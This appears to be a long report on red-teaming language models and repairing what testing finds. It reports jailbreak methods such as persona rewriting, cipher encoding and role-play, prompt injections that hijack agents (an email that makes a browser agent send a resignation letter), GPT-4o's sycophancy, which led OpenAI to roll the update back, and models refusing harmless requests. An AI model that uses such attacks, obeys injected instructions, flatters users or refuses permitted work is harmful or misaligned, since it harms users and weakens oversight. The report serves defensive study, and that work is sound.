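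*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) matches the tasks more closely. It compares entrants in a red-teaming contest with an automated search on the same 29 scenarios from AgentDojo, a test set for attacks on AI agents. The best participant to try all 29 succeeded in 75% of them and the search in 69%, a difference of about two scenarios. The contestants collectively needed fewer queries, and the best participant used as few as 50, while the search needed 800 to reach 69%. But the contestants put more effort into some scenarios than others, and the comparison is between the most successful contestant and a single program. Together with the Crucible data, the results suggest that a skilled attacker can match a good search but an average visitor who makes eight attempts can't.

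### PersonaTeaming

Most attack software varies the topic of a request and the trick used to disguise it. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, also varies who seems to be asking. The team built an automated version and an interactive one.

The automated version works like this:

1. The software takes a harmful request from HarmBench, a public collection, as its starting point.
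2. RainbowPlus, an existing attack tool, picks a category of risk and a style of attack.
3. The software adds a persona. "Expert" personas, such as a political strategist, have a profession, skills and a motive. "Ordinary user" personas, such as a yoga instructor, have details like age, religion, politics and wealth.
4. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrites the request to suit all of these.
5. The target model replies, and GPT-4o judges whether the reply is unsafe.

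For example, one starting request was for an argument that women are less intelligent than men. With the strategist persona, it became a question about which studies a political campaign could interpret selectively.

The software can use one fixed persona or invent new ones. When it invents one, GPT-4o scores the new persona and the current one from 0 to 1 for how well each suits the request, and the software keeps the one with the higher score. If the scores tie, it keeps the new persona, which stops the search from settling on one.

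Deng and colleagues ran the different versions against six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. The averages were:

| Method | Attack success rate | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| With a fixed historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| With a fixed political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| With a fixed stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| With a fixed yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
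| With invented experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| With invented ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas raised the success rate, and inventing them on the fly also made the wording more varied. Personas did not always help, since the two fixed ordinary users did slightly worse than no persona. The revisionist persona may have done best because of one effective trick, setting requests in earlier periods of history.

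The variety score measures how few words the prompts have in common. A higher score could mean that the software found new kinds of harm, or only that it reworded requests for the same harm. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, judged the replies and was one of the six targets, so a blind spot in that model could affect every stage.

The interactive version, the Playground, lets testers write personas in their own words. They can tell the software what to emphasise, choose the starting requests and set how many variations they want. They can then edit the results by hand, ask for suggestions when they get stuck, or go back and change the persona.

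Eleven people who test generative AI for a living spent about 10 minutes rewriting requests by hand, then 10 minutes with a tool that offered fixed categories and attack styles, and then 30 minutes with the Playground. Ten of them wrote a persona based on themselves. All said that some of the resulting prompts surprised them, even though they had written the personas.

Several participants were more willing to push towards harmful material when they wrote about an invented character. One explained, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." Staff asked to attack their own firm's product may therefore be avoiding the worst cases without anyone noticing.

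Participants who edited the generated prompts more had more successful attacks (correlation 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). One person made nine edits and succeeded four times, while the one who wrote the most personas made three edits and never succeeded. Deng and colleagues conclude that testers do better to keep refining a prompt than to invent more personas. That may be right, but the evidence comes from eleven people, and some may have edited more because their attacks were already close to working.

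The study can't show that the Playground works better than red-teaming by hand, because everyone used it last, after practising with the other two methods, and for about three times as long as either. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order may have inflated how well people did and call for an experiment that varies the order.

Deng and colleagues also warn that personas can become stereotypes. One participant thought most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group instead of its members speaking. The researchers recommend that people from the relevant community review personas for high-stakes uses. They also want testers to report the personas that failed to produce harm, so that nobody reads the results as a ranking of which groups make the best attackers.

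### Which advantages the experiments support

The usual case for automation is that it tests more broadly, works faster, can repeat its tests and spares people from harmful material. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) makes most of this case and describes manual testing as slow, costly and inconsistent.

There is good evidence that AdaTest speeds up testing. In its expert study, the same people used two tools in random order and found failures five times as fast with AdaTest. But the study tested people working with software, not software alone, and the failures were mostly wrong labels on short sentences. Nobody knows whether the gain would be as large for dosage advice, where a pharmacist needs several minutes to check each answer.

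Better coverage is harder to establish. The Crucible study counted solutions, AdaTest++ counted topics that its users had named themselves, and PersonaTeaming compared words. None of them measured what share of a system's faults a method found. Software that works from a fixed list of risks can leave the same gaps in every round, however many prompts it writes. The pharmacy could learn more from the two-team overlap estimate, treating its human testers as one team and its software as the other.

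Software can repeat a stored test exactly, but Srivastava and colleagues note that attack success rates still vary from session to session. They suggest running the tests several times to get a usable benchmark. They also warn against comparing rates across applications, since questions that make sense for a bank's chatbot may mean little for another service.

Little research has tested whether automation protects testers from distress. Automation can write the harmful prompts, but someone still has to read the important replies. Ganguli and colleagues let workers choose topics they could tolerate and let reviewers preview conversations. Reviewers who answered their survey reported few negative feelings, but the survey was optional, and people who found the work upsetting may have left before answering. The Playground's invented characters gave testers some emotional distance, though these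 testers also went further into sensitive material. Neither study compared testers' distress with and without automation.

People are supposed to be better than automated methods at understanding context and culture, noticing new kinds of harm and judging how serious a failure is. AdaTest's political experiment is the best evidence here that they understand context better, since testers wrote more believable statements for their own side than for the other.

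There is less evidence on culture. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) argues that company teams are too narrow to cover a whole society's concerns. It describes a US exercise with 457 participants, open to any adult resident, and a Singapore-led exercise that covered nine countries and their languages. One task in the US exercise was to get harmful food advice from a meal planner. The two exercises show that public testing on this scale is possible, but neither included a matched company team or automated attacker for comparison, so they can't show how many extra faults the wider mix of people found.

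The argument that people notice new harms rests on individual cases. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, report that outside testers caught GPT-4o's voice feature unintentionally imitating the user's voice. An automated grader that looked only for forbidden words would have missed it. But OpenAI chose these examples from its own work, and they don't show how often people make such discoveries or whether newer software could make them.

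Ahmad and colleagues combine human and automated red-teaming by having people write an initial set of prompts, which software then expands. Microsoft's red team also kept people involved in its testing of 100 products. AdaTest gives some experimental support for this division of work. There is less evidence that people judge harm reliably, since Ganguli's raters agreed poorly with one another.

The software in these comparisons also dates quickly. AdaTest relied on GPT-3 and PersonaTeaming on GPT-4o, and later models may write better attacks or resist old ones better. The pharmacy could get a more current answer by running a small trial that gives the same testers equal time with and without the software, in random order, on one unchanged version of the chatbot. A pharmacist would judge the failures without knowing which method had found them.

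## Experiments on repairing the failures that testing finds

A team can make a failed test pass without making the service much safer, so researchers usually try a repaired system on held-out tests as well. They also send it harmless requests, because a system that refuses everything would pass any test for harmful content.

Most of these experiments concern jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. They provide less evidence about honest customers who get wrong answers.

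### Build it, break it, fix it

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, applied an idea from research on writing secure programs to a filter for offensive messages. They first trained the filter on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but that the filter would pass as safe. A worker could score up to five points in a round, with two tries for each point. Once the researchers had 1,000 successful messages, they retrained the filter on these and all the earlier data, and the workers attacked the new version.

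Over three rounds, the workers' average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then to 1.6. Their messages also became subtler, with less profanity and more negation, and some used figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word.

Training on attacks improved the filter more than training on ordinary offensive messages did. Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 offensive messages from people who were not trying to get past a filter, and trained a second filter on those. They tested both filters on held-out messages from the three attack rounds, using a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed messages and false alarms. The filter trained on attacks scored 67.6 and the other 41.8. The first filter's training messages came from the same rounds as the test messages, though, so this shows only that it had learned to handle familiar kinds of attack.

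The researchers then showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to write the next message, which the filter still judged alone. The workers' average score rose to 2.89. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" looks harmless by itself but is harmful as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" Training the filter on more single messages would not have fixed this, because it couldn't see the question. The researchers had to give it the earlier messages as well as new training examples.

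The repairs also caused more false alarms. On the original Wikipedia comments, the share of the filter's flags that were correct fell from 85% to 71% over the three rounds. For every 1,000 offensive comments, the first version caught 815 and wrongly flagged about 141 harmless ones. The last version caught 861 and wrongly flagged about 346, an increase of 46 catches and about 205 false alarms. The filter trained on ordinary offensive messages stayed at 82%, which suggests that the attack examples, and the tuning that went with them, caused most of the increase in false alarms.

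### Microsoft's work on Phi-3

Microsoft used a similar cycle to retrain whole models. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe five stages in their work on Phi-3, a family of small language models:

1. The team assembled safety examples from public datasets and wrote new ones in response to the red team's reports.
2. They trained the model on these examples, mixed with ordinary examples of good answers.
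3. They ran automated tests to choose the most promising versions.
4. A separate red team attacked those versions with direct requests, known jailbreaks and longer conversations.
5. The team used the test results and the red team's findings to decide what the next training data should cover.

The team often alternated between training and automated tests before giving the red team a version to attack. It then repeated the whole cycle for "several rounds", but did not report how many.

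After the cycle, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to prompts the red team had used. The red team's findings had also guided the training, so attacks that had played no part in the repairs would have been a harder test. In Microsoft's later work on Phi-3.5, one model withstood common jailbreaks in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, but role-play over several messages still drew out violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages.

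The final Phi-3 models also refused many harmless requests. Haider and colleagues measured this with XSTest, a public set of 250 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% of the harmful requests and 12.4% of the harmless ones. Meta's Llama-3-8B refused 81.5% of the harmful requests but only 2.4% of the harmless ones, so a model can be about as strict while refusing far fewer harmless requests. The published results include no XSTest figures for Phi-3 before the cycle, so we can't tell from them how many of the harmless requests were refused because of the repairs.

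### Rapid response

Retraining a model takes too long when an attack is already spreading among users. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed accepting that some jailbreaks will succeed and blocking each kind soon after it appears. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

Their method starts with one successful jailbreak. A language model summarises the trick behind it and writes prompts that use the same trick to ask for other harmful things. The researchers made 1,000 such attempts for each type of jailbreak and used the results, together with harmless messages, to update the defence. In the most successful version, the defence was a filter that reads each message before the main model does, and they updated it by training it further.

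They tried this on six types of jailbreak and three models. They tested the repaired systems on new prompts of each type and on altered versions of the attacks. For example, if the observed attack hid its request in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, the altered version used Morse code.

After seeing one example of each type of attack, the retrained filter cut the success rate more than 240-fold on familiar attacks and more than 15-fold on altered ones. Without generated variants, about 12% of attacks across both groups still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when all 1,000 attempts to generate variants were used. A simpler repair, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules to catch the attacks, also did well on familiar attacks but noticeably worse on altered ones.

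The retrained filter refused harmless messages only slightly more often than before. Peng and colleagues took the harmless training messages from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and measured refusals on the same collection, so the increase could be larger for a service whose customers write differently.

The altered attacks were also only partly unfamiliar, since each was a variant of a type the filter had already been exposed to. The researchers prepared them in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the updated filter and look for a way round it. The method depends on someone noticing the first successful attack, and the pharmacy's customers may not notice a wrong dose.

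### Repair over several rounds

Later studies have tested the broader idea by automating both the attacks and the retraining. The attacks then change each round in response to the repaired model.

In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking model and a target model against each other for three rounds. In each round, the attacker pursued 600 harmful goals in conversations of up to five turns. The researchers used those conversations to improve both models, and added 1,000 harmless prompts to keep the target useful.

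They then tested every version of the target against the final attacker. For Zephyr-7B, a small open model, the attack success rate fell from 74.5% to 42.5% after the first round, 30.5% after the second and 23.5% after the third. The success rates of two attack methods not used in the training also fell, one from 43.5% to 12.5% and the other from 57.5% to 19.5%. Each round brought a smaller gain than the last, but three rounds are too few to show where the rate would level off. The final attacker had trained against the second-round target, so an attacker trained against the finished model might have done better.

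It is unclear whether these repairs made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests. Guo and colleagues report lower over-refusal scores on XSTest for both target models, but in their text they describe a 5.62% increase in over-refusal. Both models kept roughly their original scores on general tests of conversation.

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also varies the method of repair. In each round, three attack programs look for failures in the current model. The system then runs short training trials with different combinations of attack data and training method, and selects up to two of the best for full training. It adjusts the data and settings if a trial makes the model worse at following instructions or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

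A new version replaces the old one only if it resists attacks better and is no more than a small, fixed amount less helpful than the original model. Comparing helpfulness with the previous round's model instead would allow a loss of two percentage points a round to add up to ten points over five rounds. When no version passes, the process stops and keeps the last one that did.

The team tried this on four models. WildJailbreak, the familiar test below, comes from the same collection as the training requests. The team did not train the models on X-Teaming, a method that adapts its attack over several messages.

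| Model | Accepted rounds | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, X-Teaming | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.05% → 0.45% | 80.50% → 16.98% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 85.15% → 2.60% | 100.00% → 27.67% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.15% → 0.70% | 98.74% → 37.74% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.10% → 0.35% | 64.78% → 43.40% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

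This is good evidence that a repair can protect against attacks it wasn't based on. X-Teaming's average success rate against the four models fell from 86.0% to 31.5%. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues ran the same attack on four leading models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Opus 5, and it succeeded at least 56.7% of the time against each. But the repaired models still resist familiar attacks much better than unfamiliar ones. A firm that ran only the WildJailbreak test on the repaired DeepSeek model would see a failure rate below 1% and could miss an attack that works more than a third of the time.

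The effect on harmless requests was small, with some scores rising and others falling. Ministral and Safin each lost 2.8 percentage points, or seven of XSTest's 250 harmless requests. Ministral also lost about five points on a test of graduate-level science questions. These comparisons come from single runs, so chance could account for some of the smaller changes.

The table compares only the first and last versions of each model, so it does not show how much the second and third rounds contributed. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution*, which compares three rounds of attack and retraining with a single round of training on a fixed set of attacks. The models they tested read both images and text. On attacks from outside the training data, one of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B, failed 20.9% of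 the time before any repair, 7.7% after the single round and 2.5% after the three rounds.

Judging by those percentages, the test probably used only about 80 attacks, with roughly six failures after one round and two after repeated rounds. For a weaker model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, the failure rates on the hardest set of unfamiliar requests were 39.5% and 34.2%, which could be a difference of two requests. Repetition probably helps, but this experiment is too small to show by how much.

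### Prompt, filter or retraining

None of these studies compares all three kinds of repair on one system. Peng and colleagues compared filters with added prompt text, and Shi and colleagues compared a protective system prompt with retraining. The table lists their results alongside those of ReSI, but the attacks differed, so the rows can't be ranked against each other.

| Repair | Work needed | Result on unfamiliar attacks | Effect on harmless requests | Cost while the service runs |
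|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective system prompt | Write and test the text | 20.9% → 2.5% (Shi and colleagues) | Refusals rose from 2.5% to 20% | Extra text with every request |
| Retrained filter | Generate variants, then train a small model | More than 15-fold drop (Peng and colleagues) | Slight rise in refusals | A second model reads every message |
| Retrained model | Repeated attacks, training runs and tests | 86.0% → 31.5% on average (Zheng and colleagues) | From 2.8 points fewer refusals to 2.8 points more | None per request, but a new model may need the work again |

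A system prompt is the quickest of these to change, and it can work well against attacks. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the protective prompt and the three rounds of retraining each left an attack success rate of about 2.5%. But the model with the prompt refused 20% of harmless requests, while the retrained model refused none. The test seems to have included only about 40 harmless requests, so by the rule of three the retrained model's true refusal rate could be as high as about 7%, which is still well below 20%.

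The same prompt's side effects depended on the model. When Shi and colleagues added it to the model trained in a single round, refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 40%. With the model trained over repeated rounds, they reached 7.5%. Two repairs that each look acceptable can therefore be too strict together, so a deployer has to test the combination it will run. This matters even more when the developer has retrained the model and the deployer is still using its old protective prompt.

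Most of the filter's gain came from the generated examples. When Peng and colleagues used only the observed attacks, added prompt text worked better than the retrained filter. With many generated variants, the filter improved greatly, while the prompt text worked about as well as before. The pharmacy could use this method to turn the father's question into hundreds of questions about other medicines sold in several strengths. A pharmacist would have to check the examples, because if a language model wrote a wrong dose into them, the filter would learn the mistake.

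Retraining the model has the best evidence for both reach and low over-refusal, but it is also the most work. Guo and colleagues found that their method used about 20% more training text than a simpler one that corrected only the last reply in each conversation. A firm has to repeat the training when the model changes because, as Zheng and colleagues note, safety training on one version does not necessarily carry over to the next. The pharmacy rents its model, so it would have to ask the developer to do the retraining.

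### Whether repeated repair settles down

ReSI's repair process stopped by itself on all four models before it had eliminated their failures. It stopped because none of the versions it tried in the next round passed its checks. X-Teaming still succeeded between 17% and 43% of the time. Another attack program or training method might have allowed more progress, and Zheng and colleagues call for longer runs with more varied attacks.

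Sceptics argue that attackers will adapt. Peng and colleagues note that attackers have publicly broken some of the strongest defences within hours of release, and that a decade of similar research on image recognition has brought limited progress. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that attacks tailored to a particular defence can get past it.

Shi and colleagues gave a search program a collection of known attacks that succeeded 38.6% of the time against a model that was not updated during the experiment. The program combined and reworded the attacks over five generations, and the best generation succeeded 78.6% of the time. The result shows how quickly a defence can fall behind if nobody updates it.

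The usual reply is that repair can still make attacks take more work. The crowdworkers' scores in the 2019 study give a rough measure of this. If every try in a round had the same chance of success, one success took about 1.4 tries in the first round, 3.3 in the second and 5.7 in the third, so two repairs made the attack about four times as much work. When the workers could use the conversation around a message, the figure fell back to about 2.9. An appendix table suggests a larger setback, with 76.8% of the dialogue messages getting past the filter, but this is hard to reconcile with the workers' scores. On either figure, the repairs added much more work to attacks that didn't use the surrounding conversation than to attacks that did.

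Having to try four times as often may be enough to discourage a bored customer, but it is a minor nuisance to someone using a script, like the automated attackers on Crucible, unless the service limits retries. Success rates are also only a rough guide to how much time and money an attacker spends, and measuring those directly would test this argument better.

Making attacks harder helps more against some harms than others. Peng and colleagues expect rapid repair to work best when an attacker needs many successful exchanges to do serious damage, because the firm has time to spot the first few and respond. They warn against relying on it alone when a single answer could cause substantial harm. The wrong dose the father received on his first try is an example of such an answer.

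## What developers report from testing their own live services

Researchers ran most of these repair experiments on test copies, where bad answers reached no users. A firm with a live service has to find and repair faults while people are using it, and decide how much evidence it needs before releasing or withdrawing a version. OpenAI and Microsoft have published detailed accounts of how they did this. The accounts are valuable because outsiders rarely see such decisions, but each company chose what to publish and mostly measured its own results.

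### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI reported that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for someone in distress.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which software scores a model's replies and makes high-scoring kinds more likely. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

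OpenAI launched the update because the results of its prepared tests and a small user trial looked good, although some expert testers had doubts. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. Some of the expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy.

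The user trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which the new training had also rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in it whether or not its answers were good for people. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to trust the trial over the testers.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Started sending the update to users |
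| Friday 25 April | Finished the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Watched early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving acceptably |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Began the rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published a detailed account and new release rules |

The faulty version was therefore fully live for about three days before the rollback began. OpenAI said the prompt change quickly reduced much of the harm, but it gave no figures. It also didn't report how many conversations the update had affected or how often the restored version was sycophantic. We can tell from the dates how fast the company reacted, but not how much either repair helped.

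OpenAI also changed its release rules to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and made-up facts as possible reasons to block a launch. It promised to block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when user trials look good. It added sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an extra trial phase for some updates, in which volunteers give direct feedback. It promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

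These rules give a tester's unease more weight, but someone still has to decide when it is serious enough to stop a launch. The pharmacy could settle this in advance by letting its pharmacist veto a release without a failed test.

### Government testers with inside access

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. An attacker who takes control of it may be able to act in the user's name, which can do more damage than a bad answer. Two government bodies helped OpenAI test it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for security flaws. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the safeguards meant to stop people getting help with biological weapons, in ChatGPT Agent and in GPT-5, which followed in August.

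CAISI's team used early access to the product to understand how its parts fitted together, and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new security flaws. It first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself, which worked about half the time. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

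A team that tested only the ordinary software, or only the model, might have dismissed both flaws as harmless. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But OpenAI didn't say how long the flaws had been in the live product or whether CAISI repeated its attack after the fix.

UK AISI's work was slower and more repetitive. From May to August, its testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave the institute several things that an ordinary attacker would not have:

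- Prototype safeguards let the testers look for faults before customers met them.
- Versions of the model without some of its usual refusals made it easier to test the other safeguards separately.
- The written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations helped the testers see why a monitor had missed something.
- Internal policy documents told them exactly what OpenAI was trying to block.
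- Special settings switched off individual protections and account bans, so testers could carry on after an attack that would have got a customer banned.

This access made the search more efficient, but it also makes the number of successful attacks a poor estimate of what outsiders would find. OpenAI tested its bans separately. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company's launch safety report, says that OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its normal enforcement process. Staff reviewed and banned every tester active in that period. This suggests that persistent attackers would attract attention, though it doesn't show how many harmless users the process would ban.

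By the launch of ChatGPT Agent, UK AISI had completed four rounds of testing and found seven universal attacks, which are methods that work for many different harmful requests. The testers had started on an older model, o3, with earlier safeguards, and the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI said it had patched all seven, but it had not yet given the institute the updated system for more testing.

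The institute had sent more than a dozen detailed reports by the time the work on GPT-5 ended. OpenAI responded with engineering changes, better enforcement of its policies and further training for its filters. Some of the faults were in how the product's parts were connected, and they let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Testing a filter by itself would miss these faults. OpenAI also tested its improved monitors against the institute's universal attacks, but didn't publish the scores.

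OpenAI reports that UK AISI concluded the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, AISI's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they triggered many warnings while searching. This is meaningful evidence because the testers found the work harder despite months of experience. Figures for the hours or attempts each attack took would make it more useful.

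Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions to OpenAI before launch. They believed 110 of these showed unsafe conversations, and another 25 were complaints about over-refusal. Sixteen of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's risk threshold. OpenAI says it either repaired each of these or decided on review that the content was allowed, but it doesn't say how many fell into each group. FAR.AI, an outside testing group, spent 40 hours on the product and found three attacks that got past some, but not all, of the safeguards.

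OpenAI also published scores for the monitor that decides whether a reply about biology is too dangerous to show. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught 84% of the dangerous material, and about a third of its flags were wrong. The company said it had accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous replies.

The US and UK governments confirm that this work took place but add few details. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, refers readers to the companies' own posts. So does UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which also confirms that both companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Neither statement gives failure rates.

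Anthropic worked with the same two bodies on the filters for its Claude models. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal attack that disguised harmful conversations so that the filters missed them. Anthropic decided that patching that attack would leave similar ones open, so it redesigned the safeguards. It also gave the testers the filters' scores so they could see how close each attempt came to getting through. Like OpenAI, Anthropic described several weaknesses and repairs but did not publish the attacks' success rates before and after the repairs.

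### Automated attacks on the Atlas browser

In October 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can read pages, click and type for the user. This exposes ChatGPT to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the AI will read, such as a web page or an email, so that it follows them instead of the user's request. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote at the launch that the company had done extensive red-teaming and trained the model to ignore such instructions, but that prompt injection remained an unsolved problem (Fortune, 2025).

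Two months later, OpenAI sent all Atlas users a retrained model because its own software had found a new class of these attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains the process:

1. A language model writes a malicious instruction and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the instruction, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
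3. The attacking model uses this record to revise the instruction, and repeats the simulation several times before it settles on a final attack.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards attacks that work, so the attacker improves with practice.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the browser agent on the attacks that still succeed. It also uses the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

The attacker would learn much less about what to change from a simple pass or fail. OpenAI's attacker can also see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, so it might find an attack before they do.

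In one demonstration, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI says that some of the attacks took tens or hundreds of steps, and that the attacking software found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports.

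OpenAI gave no failure rate for Atlas before or after the update and didn't say how long the repair took. It advised users to keep the agent logged out of sites it didn't need, check its requests for confirmation carefully and give it narrow instructions. The company expects prompt injection to remain a problem for years.

In July 2026, it published much fuller results for GPT-Red, a newer attacker also trained by reinforcement learning. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker was trained alongside a varied group of target models. The attacker earned a reward for causing a genuine failure, and the targets earned one for resisting while still completing the user's task.

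OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the attacker model GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, compared with 13% for people. Being able to try attacks on the target first probably explains part of this gap. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people without this practice and much better with it. They also note that people may think of new kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

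OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. How safe the new model looks depends heavily on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's attacks in the user's own messages | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red's attacks hidden in outside material | Just under 4% succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | None succeeded, after staff corrected one grading mistake |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | The model resisted more than 50%, and at best 89% |

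The last row is the hardest test of whether the repair works beyond familiar cases, and its results are the weakest. Even in the second row, a persistent attacker could succeed. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the exact rate as 3.8% and notes that a sizable number of attacks would get through over hundreds of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 32% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Real attackers would also face the product's other safeguards, which Wallace and colleagues left out of this test.

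These figures don't measure how often Atlas fails. The browser agent works partly from screenshots, and GPT-Red had less training on attacks that use images. OpenAI did test GPT-Red on one live product, a vending machine in its office run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, offer a newly ordered item at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and the new safeguards were still being tested when it published the results.

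### Microsoft's 100 products

Microsoft's red team has examined a much wider range of services. It began in 2018, mainly looking for conventional security flaws and ways to fool older kinds of AI. By October 2024, it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products, including models, assistants and plugins.

The team describes each problem with a threat model, a structured account of how harm could happen. Bullwinkel and colleagues divide it into five parts. The table applies these parts to a video-processing service from their case studies and to the hypothetical pharmacy.

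| Part | Video service | Pharmacy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| System | An AI application that accepts video files | The chatbot and its leaflet search |
| Actor | A malicious user | A father with an ordinary question |
| Method | Uploading a specially made file | Asking how much syrup to give |
| Weakness | An outdated video component | Two strengths filed under one name |
| Impact | Access to internal systems | A double dose |

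Many threat models cover only attackers, but Microsoft's also covers people who run into a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when someone worked to produce it.

In the video case, the testers examined the software around the AI model and found an old version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. A malicious file could make the service send requests to internal systems that an outsider couldn't reach directly. Security specialists knew this type of flaw well, and it had nothing to do with the language model's training.

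The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment where it couldn't reach network resources. The update removed the known fault, and the isolation would limit the damage if the new version had a similar one. The pharmacy's separated leaflets and a fixed dose limit would complement each other in the same way. Microsoft didn't report how long the repair took or whether the red team attacked the service again afterwards.

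The team did most of its work by hand until the number of products made this impractical, and then built PyRIT. The tool can reword test prompts, grade replies and run ready-made attacks over several messages. It can also repeat an attack many times, which helps the team estimate how often a failure occurs. Bullwinkel and colleagues say PyRIT helped them find serious faults faster and cover more risks, but they give no figures comparing operations with and without it.

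People still choose which harms to look for and design attacks that combine several weaknesses. In one operation, testers posed as users who were grieving or thinking of harming themselves and held long conversations with the AI. Microsoft was still working with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on guidelines for judging replies to such users, so graders had no agreed standard to apply.

Only one of the report's five case studies, the one on the video service, includes a repair. In another case study, testers asked an image generator for pictures of people at work without specifying their gender. They produced 50 images for each prompt and labelled them by hand, but published only four examples and no totals.

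### A ChatGPT update with mixed results

OpenAI's reports had become more detailed by August 2026, when the company replaced the model behind everyday ChatGPT conversations. *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives scores for the new model and several earlier ones on the same tests. The figures below are the percentage of replies that did not break OpenAI's rules. The last column gives results for the version for paying customers.

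| Test | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, prepared conversations | 84.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Self-harm, simulated users | 81.6 | 83.9 | 85.2 | 96.7 | 90.1 |
| Sexual content | 88.8 | 83.6 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 91.4 |
| Gore | 81.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 76.5 |

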